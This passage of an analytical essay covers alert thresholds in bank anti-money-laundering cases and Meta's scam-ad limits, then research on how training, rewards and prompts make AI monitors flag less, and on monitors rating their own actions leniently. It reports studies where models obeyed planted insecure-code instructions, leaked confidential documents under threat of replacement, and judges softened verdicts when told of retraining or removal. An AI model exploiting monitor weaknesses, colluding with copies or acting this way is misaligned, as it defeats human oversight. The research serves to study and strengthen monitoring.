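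More alerts would not have fixed everything, because the bank did not always report suspicions that had reached its staff. In September 2011 an investigator at the bank reported that a longtime customer, the payday lender Scott Tucker, "really does hide behind a bunch of shell companies". The bank closed some of Tucker's accounts but left others open, and more than $176 million from the illegal business flowed in afterwards. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, the bank filed no suspicious activity report on Tucker until prosecutors served it with a subpoena in November 2013.

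U.S. Bancorp agreed to pay $528 million, made up of a $453 million forfeiture and a $75 million OCC fine. FinCEN assessed $185 million but accepted $70 million on top of that payment, so the agreements cost $598 million in total. Adding up the headline figures gives $788 million, which counts some of the money twice.

### The 20-point threshold at Merrill Lynch and Bank of America

U.S. Bank stopped testing when it disliked the results. Bank of America and its brokerage subsidiary, Merrill Lynch, kept testing but did not change their threshold for years. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (June 2026) describes what happened at Merrill between April 2020 and September 2024.

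Merrill relied on Event Processor, a Bank of America system that grouped related alerts and gave each group a risk score. Investigators opened a case on any group that scored at least 20 and did not look at the rest. Some alerts were referrals from employees rather than automated, and these could also go unread if their group scored below 20.

A group's score could rise as related events came in. But if the group had not become a case after 13 months, the system retired its 13-month-old events without investigation and formed a new group from the newer ones. This may have favoured criminals who moved money in small, widely spaced steps, because the system could retire the earliest steps before later ones brought the score up to 20.

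Both firms regularly reviewed samples from below the threshold and estimated the "SAR Yield", the likelihood that an investigation would lead to a report. Throughout the period, certain groups below 20 points had high estimated yields, sometimes higher than those of groups at or above the threshold. The firms did not change the threshold until December 2023.

A high yield just below a threshold means that the threshold is too strict. If the yield is higher below the threshold than above it, the score is also ranking some cases in the wrong order. Lowering the threshold brings in the high-yield groups, but investigators also have to read everything else that scores 15 or 18. With a better score, the firms could have replaced low-yield groups above the threshold with high-yield groups below it, and filed more SARs from the same number of investigations. The SEC does not publish the yields or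 say how many groups were affected, so it is unknown how much of the loss this would have avoided.

The SEC did not explain in its order why the threshold stayed the same. Merrill settled without admitting the findings, and "willfully" in this order means only that the firm knew what it was doing. But the SEC concluded from the firm's own sampling that Merrill knew, suspected or had reason to suspect that some of the unread groups would lead to SARs.

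A firm that doesn't intend to act on the results of testing below its threshold may prefer never to start. Merrill's testing supplied the evidence against it, and a firm that had never sampled below its threshold would have been harder to charge on the same grounds. Stopping did not protect U.S. Bank, because regulators treated the decision to stop as evidence too. Testing is clearly the better choice for a firm that intends to act on the results.

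Merrill paid $7.5 million. After lowering the threshold, the two firms reviewed old groups that had fallen below the previous one, and Merrill filed "numerous" late SARs. The unreported activity involved hundreds of millions of dollars. Merrill had already settled SAR cases in 2017 and 2023. In the 2023 case, regulators found that it had applied the wrong reporting threshold for more than a decade, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*. Such a repeated failure is consistent with either neglect or a deliberate policy.

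### The October 2026 penalties

Bank of America's regulator, the OCC, had raised the same problem before the SEC did. In its *Consent Order* of December 2024, the OCC found a "systemic failure" to set appropriate thresholds for turning alerts into case investigations, and too few resources for those investigations. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings. A lack of resources could be a reason to keep a threshold high, but the OCC did not say that one failing caused the other.

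On 13 October 2026 the authorities imposed much larger penalties. *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), a news summary of the OCC's announcement, reports that the bank had failed to monitor trillions of dollars in transactions properly. The bank had known for years that it was not passing potentially suspicious activity to investigators, and it was still failing to do so more than a year after the 2024 order. This suggests that lowering the Event Processor threshold in December 2023 had not solved the problem. According to *Treasury Penalizes Bank of America More Than $1.21 Billion* (2026), the bank reported more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions late.

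Three agencies announced penalties that day, and two of the penalties overlap. FinCEN assessed $1.2 billion and credited the OCC's $750 million penalty towards it, which leaves $450 million. TRACE International's *A Treasury Enforcement Action Echoes the Administration's Anti-Corruption Priorities* explains that the Office of Foreign Assets Control, which enforces sanctions, reached a separate settlement of $11.66 million. The total is about $1.21 billion. Adding all three figures would give $1.96 billion, but that counts the OCC's penalty twice.

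The penalties were not only for the 20-point threshold. According to *OCC Fines Bank of America $750M and American Express $350M* (2026), the OCC's penalty also covers wires sent with inaccurate sender names, and FinCEN's also covers poor checks on foreign banks. The agencies did not break down the penalties by violation.

The bank admits more than it did in 2024. In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty*, which covers January 2018 to July 2025, it admits the statement of facts and admits that it willfully violated the law. As in the U.S. Bank case, "willful" includes recklessness and does not require proof of an improper motive.

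Treasury alleged that the bank put revenue first and kept compliance resources to a minimum despite mounting warnings, Akiva reports in *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties*. The bank replied that it had invested billions in compliance and was "far along" in fixing the problems. Both statements could be true, since a bank with $2.7 trillion in assets can spend billions on compliance and still employ too few investigators.

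### Alerts closed by mistake at Community Federal

The OCC's *Consent Order* of April 2026, which the OCC (2026) announced that May, describes an automated alert triage system at Community Federal Savings Bank in Woodhaven, New York. The system closed "a very high percentage" of the alerts it received before anyone had looked at them. Deficiencies in its "logic, data, and methodology" caused it to close alerts that should have gone on for further review.

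A high closure rate can be acceptable. The community bank in GAO's review could have automatically closed 99% of its 7,000 alerts and still filed all nine SARs, as long as it kept the right 70. The problem with Community Federal's system is that some of the alerts it closed deserved a review. The order doesn't include the number, but it requires an independent consultant to look for past activity that went unreported.

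The OCC does not allege that the bank intended to suppress alerts. The bank's payment-processing business had grown quickly since 2020, including its dealings with foreign institutions, and its controls had not kept up. The OCC also found weak staffing and an internal auditor who missed the problems. Any understaffed bank has a reason to like a system that closes alerts, but that is not evidence that this bank planned it. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

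To an outsider, this failure could look the same as U.S. Bank's, with few alerts reaching investigators and few suspicious activity reports being filed. Reviewing a sample of closed alerts would expose both failures, but telling a faulty rule from a deliberate limit requires internal documents.

### Meta's limits on acting against scam advertisers

Platforms also have to decide how sure they must be before acting against a suspected wrongdoer, who is often a paying customer. According to internal documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, banned advertisers only if its automated systems predicted with at least 95% certainty that they were committing fraud. Meta charged higher advertising rates to those who fell below that threshold but were still likely scammers.

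According to a February 2025 document reported by Reuters, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspect advertisers from actions that could cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue. That came to about $135 million for the first half of the year. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave a selective view of the company's approach to fraud, and that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

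Under the cost rule, a 95% threshold treats banning an honest advertiser as 19 times as bad as leaving a scammer in place. That threshold is more defensible for a ban, since a mistake can ruin a small business, than for taking a closer look, where it would be absurd. It is also more defensible because Meta's systems had scored the doubtful cases and its prices reflected the scores. The approach is weaker for advertisers at, say, 80%. A higher price may discourage them, but Meta also earns money from those who stay, and the users they defraud bear the loss.

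A revenue limit is harder to defend because it has nothing to do with the evidence. If the team had reached such a limit, it would have had to leave the next advertiser alone even at 99% certainty. U.S. Bank's caps worked in much the same way, but they limited staff costs rather than lost sales. Meta disputes that its figure ever operated as such a limit.

### How the mechanisms compare

| Mechanism | What happens to a suspicious case | What the record shows about motive |
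|---|---|---|
| Alert caps (U.S. Bank) | It gets no alert once the month's number is used up | Saving on staff, according to internal memos and FinCEN's findings |
| Repeat-alert suppression (U.S. Bank) | It gets no alert if the account had one in the past 90 days | No separate motive for this rule |
| Unrevised threshold (Merrill Lynch and Bank of America) | It stays below 20 points and is eventually retired | Knowledge of the likely misses; Treasury alleges that Bank of America put revenue first |
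| Auto-closing (Community Federal) | Software closes the alert before anyone reads it | None alleged; the OCC found technical faults |
| Ending the test (U.S. Bank) | Nothing changes for the case, but the bank no longer learns of the miss | Avoiding evidence of a known problem, according to FinCEN |
| Certainty and revenue limits (Meta) | The advertiser stays, sometimes at a higher price | Documents refer to lost revenue; Meta denies a hard limit |

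U.S. Bank's decision to end below-threshold testing is the most revealing of these decisions, because saving money hardly explains it. The test covered a limited number of transactions, and stopping it would have freed few of the bank's 30 investigators for other work. It was also finding reportable cases about half the time. The other decisions, including the caps, each reduce someone's workload or protect some income, so an operator can make them for ordinary business reasons and give little thought to the missed cases.

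## Can training or instructions teach an AI monitor to flag less?

U.S. Bank and Merrill Lynch limited their monitors from outside, by capping alerts or not reviewing low scores. A developer can also make the monitor itself flag less, through its training examples, rewards or prompt. This shrinks the alert queue much as a cap would, but leaves the threshold in the settings unchanged.

### How penalties become a threshold

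In supervised training, a developer shows the model past cases labelled bad or harmless and adjusts it until its outputs fit the labels. The usual scoring doesn't favour under-reporting, because the best output for a group of similar cases is the share of them that are bad. If 30% of transfers with a certain pattern were criminal, the model learns to score such transfers 0.3.

The developer can change that by weighting the two errors differently. If errors on harmless cases carry weight F and errors on bad cases carry weight M, a case with probability p of being bad gets the score

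pM / (pM + (1 − p)F)

The score exceeds 0.5 when p exceeds F/(F + M), the threshold from the cost rule. Suppose a developer sets F = 4 and M = 1 to get rid of false alarms. A transfer with a 60% chance of being criminal then scores 0.27, so a monitor that flags scores above 0.5 doesn't flag it. The operator sees a threshold of 0.5, but the monitor flags only transfers with more than an 80% chance of being criminal.

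Many language-model monitors answer only yes or no. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) notes that picking the more likely answer amounts to using a threshold of 0.5, and finds that this threshold is often a poor choice for medical images. Such a threshold treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

In reinforcement learning, the model acts, the developer scores the action, and training makes high-scoring actions more common. If each false alarm lowers the model's score by F and each miss lowers it by M, the model scores best on average by flagging whenever the probability of a real problem is above F/(F + M). Training therefore pushes it towards that threshold, even though it never has to state a probability.

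### Misses that nobody finds

A penalty for a miss reaches the model only if someone discovers the miss. False alarms are easy to discover, because a reviewer opens each alert. Misses come to light through a victim's complaint, a later investigation or luck. If people find and penalise only a share q of them, the expected penalty for silence falls from pM to pqM. Flagging is then cheaper when (1 − p)F < pqM, or:

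p > F/(F + qM)

Suppose F = 1 and M = 20. If people discover every miss, the learned threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. If they discover only 5% of misses, qM is 1 and the threshold is 50%. The monitor then ignores a case with a 40% chance of being bad, even though nobody chose that threshold and the developer still considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

A developer who knew q could correct for it by raising M to 400. But q is hard to know, and it varies with the offence, because theft victims complain and money laundering often has no victim who notices. If people discover half of missed thefts and 1% of missed laundering, a monitor trained with the same penalties for both will learn a threshold of 9% for theft and 83% for laundering.

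### How missed cases become harmless ones

The formula gives an undiscovered miss no penalty. Training sets can also include the miss as a harmless case, which is worse. This is known as the selective labels problem, in which the monitor's own decisions determine which cases get a reliable label.

Suppose 1,000 transfers share a pattern and 300 of them are criminal. The monitor correctly gives each a 30% chance of being criminal, but its alert threshold is 40%, so nobody reviews them. Complaints later expose 15 of the crimes, or 5%. The operator labels the other 285 harmless in the next training set, along with the 700 legitimate transfers. The retrained monitor learns to score such transfers at 1.5%. Even if the operator then lowers the threshold to 5%, the monitor still won't flag them.

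With F = 1, M = 20 and q = 5%, these labels raise the threshold for unreviewed kinds of case to about 95%, compared with 50% when undiscovered misses merely go unpunished. The threshold is higher because a correct alert on a mislabelled crime counts as a false alarm.

The damage can spread to cases the monitor used to flag. Suppose another 1,000 transfers look similar, 450 of them are criminal, and reviewers have labelled them all correctly. A model that can tell the two groups apart will keep flagging the new group. A model that treats them as one pattern is trained on 465 known crimes in 2,000 transfers, or 23%, and stops flagging both groups. By the next retraining, complaints have exposed only about 38 of the 750 crimes, and the learned score falls to 2%. Tests against the operator's own records would not reveal the problem, because the records contain the same mistake. Below-threshold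 testing, like the testing U.S. Bank ended, would supply some of the missing labels.

### Measures that reward silence

If one case in 1,000 is bad, a monitor that never flags is right 99.9% of the time. The looser monitor in the million-case example is right only 99.0% of the time, so a developer who picks the more accurate monitor will choose the one that never flags. Accuracy counts a missed bad case and a false alarm equally, so the most accurate policy is to flag a case only when the probability that it is bad is above 50%. When bad cases are rare, the evidence may seldom be strong enough for that.

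Reviewers' complaints have a similar effect, because people complain about alerts that waste their time but not about alerts they never received. If complaints were the only training signal, q would be zero and the threshold would be F/F, or 100%. Rewarding useful alerts helps, but if the reward for a useful alert equals the penalty for a useless one, the monitor does best by flagging only when it thinks a problem is more than 50% likely, however harmful a miss would be.

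The argument so far is arithmetic, and few experiments have directly tested monitors trained or told to keep alerts down. None of the experiments below varied q or followed the labelling loop through several rounds, but they do show how far training and prompts can move a criterion.

### A code reviewer built to comment less

The closest real case is OpenAI's automated code reviewer, which reads proposed changes to software and comments on likely bugs. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI trained it to make a higher proportion of useful comments and accepted "modestly reduced recall" as a tradeoff. They argue that a tool that makes too many useless comments protects nobody, because developers bypass it.

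Their formula for whether a comment is worthwhile adds the time spent checking it to the cost rule. Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm does another 10 minutes' worth of damage. A comment is then worthwhile if its chance of being right exceeds 20/70, or 29%.

They also varied the instructions, from reporting only serious bugs the reviewer was sure of to reporting everything it found. Narrower instructions produced fewer but more reliable comments and caught fewer bugs, so instructions can make a capable monitor report less. Teams can write such guidelines into their own code repositories, so the people under review can influence how much the reviewer reports. Letting them reduce reporting is sensible for spelling mistakes in a research notebook but riskier for security holes.

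The success measures mostly cover comments the reviewer made. Developers changed their code after 52.7% of comments, and more than 80% of reactions were positive. Dropping doubtful comments would probably improve both figures, even if the reviewer then missed more problems. Trębacz and colleagues measured recall in one test, but only on bugs that people had already identified, a limit they acknowledge. They also found that fewer accepted changes later needed bug fixes, which is some evidence about misses. They don't say that reactions served as a training reward.

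OpenAI's later system for approving an agent's riskier actions has a similar gap. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that it approved 99.1% of the real actions agents submitted. They compared its approvals with those of users, but warn that users sometimes approve commands they don't fully understand. If a tired user had approved a harmful action, the system's approval of the same action would count as a success. To measure misses, they used synthetic cases, and the system blocked 90.3% of those in which an agent overstepped its task. There is still a strong case for interrupting users rarely, because some who were asked too often switched to a mode with no such checks.

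### Reinforcement learning in security triage

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested language models that decide which security alerts analysts see, using a simulated network modelled on Google's. Over a day and a half, detectors raised 114 alerts, of which 65 were real and covered 39 attacks. Google's Gemini 3.1 flash-lite cut false alarms from about 33 a day to 3, but left 17 of the 39 attacks without any alert. Gemini 4 cut false alarms almost as much and left 12 attacks without any alert.

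Flash-lite spared analysts fewer than three false alarms for every attack it missed, which is a bad trade for a security team. But more than half of the alerts in this simulation were real. If real attacks were much rarer, flash-lite would spare analysts far more false alarms per missed attack at the same error rates.

Canale then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to do the same job, first with supervised training and then with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each alert and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Closing a harmless alert scored 1 point, and sending it to review scored 0. Closing an alert for a real attack scored −1, and sending it to review scored 0.5. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, the expected score is 1 − 2p for closing it and 0.5p for sending it to review, so closing scores higher on average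 whenever p is below 40%.

Canale left ten attack types out of training and ran the reinforcement step six times from the same supervised model, with some variations. The table shows the share of alerts each version closed, along with d′ and c calculated from the figures for familiar attacks.

| Training | Familiar attack alerts closed | Unfamiliar attack alerts closed | False alarms closed | d′ | c |
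|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass | 11% | 36% | 89% | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Supervised, two passes | 2% | 13% | 89% | 3.2 | −0.4 |
| Reinforcement added after one pass, six runs | 14–34% | 43–86% | 94–99% | 2.5–2.9 | 0.3–0.9 |

Every reinforcement run made the monitor close more attacks without reporting them. On familiar attacks, it could still tell attacks from harmless activity about as well as before, or slightly better, but it needed stronger evidence to report one, so training had taught it to report less. A second pass of supervised training had the opposite effect.

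Canale hypothesizes that the monitor learned to close any alert it considered less than 40% likely to be an attack, because its reward favored doing so, and that unfamiliar attacks looked the least suspicious. The figures give some reason to doubt this. In the most extreme run, the monitor closed about 39 more alerts for familiar attacks than the supervised model did, and about 15 more false alarms. Closing an attack instead of reviewing it loses 1.5 points and closing a false alarm gains 1, so the monitor earned less reward on these alerts than the supervised model. Only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups of answers in each run gave any training signal, so chance may have played a large part.

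Raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5 should have lowered the threshold to 15%. Closures of unfamiliar attacks fell from 57% to 43% in one pair of runs but rose from 67% to 70% in the other. This is partly because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. When a group contains only "close" and "review" answers, a difference of 5.5 points between their rewards has the same effect as a difference of 1.5. A miss and a false alarm therefore carry equal weight in such groups, which implies a threshold nearer 50% than 15%. As a result, a heavy penalty for misses can have little effect on what the model learns.

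Reinforcement learning does not inherently teach a monitor to flag less, however. When Canale included all the attack types in supervised training, the model closed 27% of attack alerts, and reinforcement learning reduced this to 16% in a single run. *OSReward* (2026) describes a judge of computer-using agents that at first passed too many failed runs. Its developers gave it supervised training and then reinforcement learning on about 3,100 runs, mostly failures that it tended to pass. Both steps made it less lenient and more balanced.

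### Training on one kind of misbehaviour

A monitor can also learn to flag less from a narrow set of examples, without any special penalty for false alarms. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on 3,010 cases, half of them misbehaviour, each paired with a harmless response to the same request. They also trained Qwen3-4B monitors on various kinds of misbehaviour, but not on specification gaming in code, in which a model exploits a loophole in how its work is checked. The table shows how these monitors handled specification gaming.

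| Training data | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49% | 35% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Insecure code | 86% | 6% | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Answers swayed by misleading hints | 7% | 89% | 0.2 | −1.4 |
| All the training data | 70% | 7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Neither narrow training set taught the monitor to recognise gaming. When tested for gaming, one version flagged almost nothing and the other flagged almost everything. The first version would have looked excellent to a developer who tested it only on insecure code, where its misses fell from 59% to zero and its false alarms from 29% to 3%. It had probably learned to equate misbehaviour with insecure code. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with a model twice the size.

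The choice of model affects how readily a monitor flags, even without extra training. Across 22 models, those with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). The correlation is moderate because some models did better than others on both counts. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini raised many false alarms and missed little, while GPT-5-Nano did the reverse on the same monitoring task. Most of these models are now outdated, but an operator that switches to a newer one may still change the monitor's criterion for flagging without meaning to.

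### Prompts that ask for restraint

Yang and colleagues also compared three prompts. The first asked only for a yes-or-no judgment, the second required quoted evidence, and the third added labelled examples. Each cell gives misses and false alarms, with c in brackets.

| Model | Yes or no | Quoted evidence | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36%, 32% (0.1) | 25%, 50% (−0.3) | 18%, 48% (−0.4) |
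| DeepSeek-V3 | 17%, 41% (−0.4) | 13%, 53% (−0.6) | 22%, 35% (−0.2) |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15%, 36% (−0.3) | 7%, 58% (−0.8) | 11%, 46% (−0.6) |
| Qwen3-14B | 30%, 39% (−0.1) | 20%, 36% (−0.2) | 30%, 29% (0.0) |

The evidence prompt told monitors to be "conservative" and to report nothing if the evidence was insufficient. Still, false alarms rose sharply in three of the four models. Yang and colleagues think having to find quotations encourages monitors to read too much into a text. The prompt also defined misbehaviour more broadly than the yes-or-no version did, which may have contributed to the increase.

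Telling a model in numbers how bad each error is does not work reliably either. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, asked four older open models to classify patients' diabetes risk. The prompts used three wordings to describe a miss as up to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, or the reverse. The models responded correctly in both cases for only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording. In most of the others, a larger number shifted the answers in the same direction whichever error it applied to.

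Newer models also have trouble keeping probability estimates separate from the consequences of errors. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four AI code reviewers, including GPT-5.5, to estimate the chance that a software patch would fail and to accept or reject it. One version of the prompt treated both errors as equally bad, while another treated accepting a bad patch as ten times as bad as rejecting a good one and gave the resulting rejection threshold, a 9% chance of failure. The severity of the errors should have affected only the decision, but the estimates changed by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, in directions that varied between reviewers. For one reviewer, the change was not clearly larger than the usual variation between repeated answers.

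The warning about bad patches did not make the reviewers strict enough. The test contained one good and one bad patch for each software issue, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have lost 1 point per issue. The reviewers lost between 1.4 and 3.7. GPT-5.5 lost the most, so it must have accepted at least 27% of the bad patches. When Kudum and colleagues used code to apply the 9% threshold to estimates made when both kinds of error carried the same penalty, the losses fell to between 1.0 and 1.1, though almost no patches passed.

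Training may be a more dependable way to set a threshold. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) found that small models often acted against their own stated probabilities. They trained six such models to keep their estimates steady when the potential losses changed and to choose the action with the lower expected loss. The models became substantially more consistent, including on subjects absent from their training. The same method could presumably teach a threshold that suits the operator rather than the public.

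### Evidence that makes monitors flag more

The material a monitor reads can shift its criterion for flagging even when its instructions stay the same. *Beyond Accuracy* tested this with five AI overseers and 19 restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation had a correct version and a version that broke one of the user's requirements. Some were shown alone, and others with an account of how carefully the assistant had checked them. These accounts came from templates and proved nothing, and the overseers could always see the reviews that exposed each error.

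Over 4,551 judgments, the overseers caught at least 99% of the errors however detailed the account was, so the accounts don't seem to have made them less vigilant. But when the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, false alarms rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one. The criterion fell from −0.9 to −1.6, while d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. Those values are rough because the hit rates are so close to 100%, but the rise in false alarms is clear.

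The effect depended heavily on the model. Alibaba's qwen3-next-80b rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no account and 96% with the most elaborate one, which falsely claimed an extra check when the recommendation was wrong. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 22% to 30%. Naming the restaurant in each review cut qwen3-next-80b's rate from 96% to 65%.

Among 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, the detailed accounts helped the overseers catch about 7 more errors but also led them to reject about 105 more correct recommendations. That is worthwhile only if missing an error is at least 15 times as bad as rejecting a correct recommendation. The errors were easy to spot, so the experiment doesn't show whether a convincing account could hide a subtler error.

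## Do AI monitors go easier on themselves or on other AI systems?

Penalties and prompts change how readily a monitor flags any actor. A monitor can also go easier on particular actors, and sometimes it is judging its own actions. For example, coding agents review their own changes before a person merges them, and assistants decide whether their own next action is safe. Self-monitoring takes little extra compute because the model has already read the material, but it relies on the model judging its own actions as strictly as anyone else's.

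### The same action, judged in three settings

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested that assumption by keeping an action fixed and changing where it appeared in a conversation. In a fresh context, the user's message contains the action, and the model rates it as an outsider would. In the previous-turn format, the action is in the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it in one reply. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own work than when it appears in a fresh context.

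The study covers ten models (though it lists eleven) from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released in 2024 or 2025. In one task, the models wrote patches for real software issues and then rated how likely the patches were to be correct. In another, Khullar and colleagues planted code comments disguised as the project maintainers' instructions to do something insecure, such as use an unsafe database query. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, so any monitor that approved one had missed a security flaw. In one setting, self-attribution made a monitor five times as likely to approve such a patch.

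In a simulated office, models handled a company's email under threat of replacement and could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the same disclosure appeared as its own action. Ratings are noisy, so some changes would happen anyway, but large changes towards leniency were five to ten times as common as large changes towards strictness.

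Every model showed the bias in at least one task, but not in all of them. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before answering did not consistently reduce the bias.

### Why a new threshold doesn't fix it

In the patch-writing task, where software tests showed which patches worked, the monitor's ratings of its own patches rose more for failing patches than for working ones. This made the monitor worse at telling them apart, as well as more lenient. An operator could correct for a uniform two-point increase by moving the threshold two points, but moving the threshold can't fully correct for an uneven increase like this one.

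Khullar and colleagues measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the monitor rates a randomly chosen bad case worse than a randomly chosen good one. This measure does not depend on the threshold. The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, so the monitor misordered about 1 pair in 100. It fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format (about 8 pairs in 100) and 0.89 in the same-turn format (about 11 in 100). The table converts these figures into d′ and a hit rate, using the bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory.

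| Format | AUROC | d′ | Failing patches caught at a 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 3.3 | 98% |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 2.0 | 76% |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 1.7 | 67% |

The last column assumes that the operator resets the threshold for each format. An operator that kept the fresh-context threshold would catch even fewer failing patches, because the ratings have drifted upwards.

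### Why a label changes so little

Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written a patch had little effect on how the model rated it. They showed models the same insecure patches in a fresh context and attributed them to the model itself, to another model, or to no one in particular. For any given model, the average ratings were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The effect was large, however, when the patch appeared in the model's own earlier message.

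Khullar and colleagues propose that producing an action works like a commitment. Developers train models to behave coherently across a conversation, and condemning an action right after taking it is incoherent. A user's message that labels an action as the model's own creates no such tension, because the model took no action in that conversation. They compare this to people who keep investing in a failing project because they started it. The comparison is suggestive, but the mechanism inside the model is still unknown.

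The position of the text alone doesn't explain the bias either. When the researchers put one model's patch into another model's earlier message, the bias was much weaker and often disappeared. It was strongest when the model had written the patch and the conversation also presented the patch as the model's own, so the models must be responding to something in their own text.

The finding about labels may not hold everywhere. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that labels do bias AI judges, in both directions. A label could plausibly matter more when a judge compares the quality of two answers than when it looks for a security hole.

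### How tests on fixed examples hide the bias

Developers usually test a monitor on stored actions written by people or other models, where self-attribution bias is weakest. On code from another model, the same-turn and previous-turn formats both reached an AUROC of 0.99, so a developer would see no reason to avoid them. Once deployed, the monitor would judge its own output, where the two formats reached only 0.89 and 0.92. A threshold chosen on the stored actions would then let through more bad patches than the developer expected.

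Part of the gap in this comparison may come from the change of monitor, because in the figure that illustrates it, GPT-5 rates its own code in one condition and Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's code in the other. The comparison between a fresh context and the model's own turn avoids this problem, because the same model rates its own code in both.

Tests with fixed examples can even make models appear biased against their own work. Khullar and colleagues also had the models rate the harmfulness of ready-made essays presented as the models' own. Seven of the ten models rated the essays more harshly, on average, than in a fresh context. Gemma 3 27B had the largest shift towards harshness, at 2.4 points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 0.7 points more lenient. However, ratings did shift towards leniency in another fixed set, 200 prewritten computer-use scenarios, many of them involving scam emails.

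A simple remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation and ask for the rating there. This takes more compute than a follow-up question, because the model has to process the material again. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so it is unclear how large the bias would be after hours of work on a real project.

### Preferring one's own style

Self-attribution bias differs from self-preference, in which an AI judge favours its own writing over someone else's. Tests of self-preference compare different texts, whereas Khullar and colleagues compared ratings of the same text. An operator can remove the cue that triggers self-attribution bias by using a fresh context, but a judge's preference for its own style would remain.

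Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own answers may be better. As Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's may be right every time. Early tests would have counted this preference as bias.

Familiarity is another possible cause. Models find their own text predictable, and judges tend to score predictable text more highly. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared each judge's own outputs with other models' outputs that the judge found similarly predictable. It measured self-preference as a ratio, where 1 means no preference. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on coding problems but only 1.03 on health questions. On coding problems, it reached 1.88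 for outputs that the judge correctly recognised as its own. Familiarity therefore does not explain all of the preference in coding, and recognition seems to play a part.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds, from data on how models choose between texts, that models tend to prefer AI-written text but have no detectable extra preference for their own. If monitors had the same taste, they might favour any AI agent over a person. But liking a piece of writing is quite different from overlooking misconduct, and a monitor reading an agent's log judges what the agent did more than how well it wrote.

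### Telling a bias from a goal

Research on AI control looks for ways to use AI systems safely without assuming that they are trustworthy. It has proposed using a capable but untrusted model as a monitor, but such a monitor might not report a copy of itself. This could be because its judgement is biased or because it has a goal of protecting the copy, and the two causes call for different remedies.

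A judgement bias depends on features of the case, such as its format, wording or familiarity, regardless of the verdict's consequences. A model with the goal of protecting another system would instead be lenient when a bad report would harm that system and accurate when the report would have no consequences. Removing the cue that triggers a bias should eliminate it, but might not stop a model with a protective goal, which could work out in other ways whose conduct it was judging.

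The results of Khullar and colleagues suggest a bias rather than deliberate self-protection. In most of their tasks, the ratings had no consequences for the model. Telling a model that an action was its own also made little difference, although a self-protective model would have had good reason to use that information. Khullar and colleagues think the effect is unlikely to have the same causes as deliberate collusion. They therefore warn that showing a model has no hidden intentions does not rule out this kind of leniency, and that finding the leniency is not strong evidence of hidden intentions.

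Some leniency towards AI agents involves no favouritism. In *OSReward*, most judges of computer-using agents accepted too many failed runs as successes, though a few, including GPT-5.2, were stricter. The judges relied much more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so a closing claim of success misled them, as it did the judges in Advani's study. They might well have been just as lenient with a person who submitted the same confident account.

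### Telling the judge what is at stake

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a judge's verdicts depend on the consequences for the model being judged. Three open models, all now outdated, judged 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe under four prompts. One prompt mentioned no consequences. Each of the others described one consequence for the judged model: retraining for low scores, permanent removal for low scores, or deployment to millions of users for high scores.

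The largest drop in the main safety test came from the promise of wider deployment. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% of subtly harmful answers in one benchmark when no consequences were mentioned, and 23.3% with the promise. Most changes were much smaller. In the detailed results, the share of harmful answers flagged across the two safety benchmarks fell by an average of about 3 percentage points with the retraining prompt and 2 with each of the other prompts. In 72 comparisons covering harmful and harmless answers, the judges flagged a smaller share in 46, a larger share in 16 and the same share in 10.

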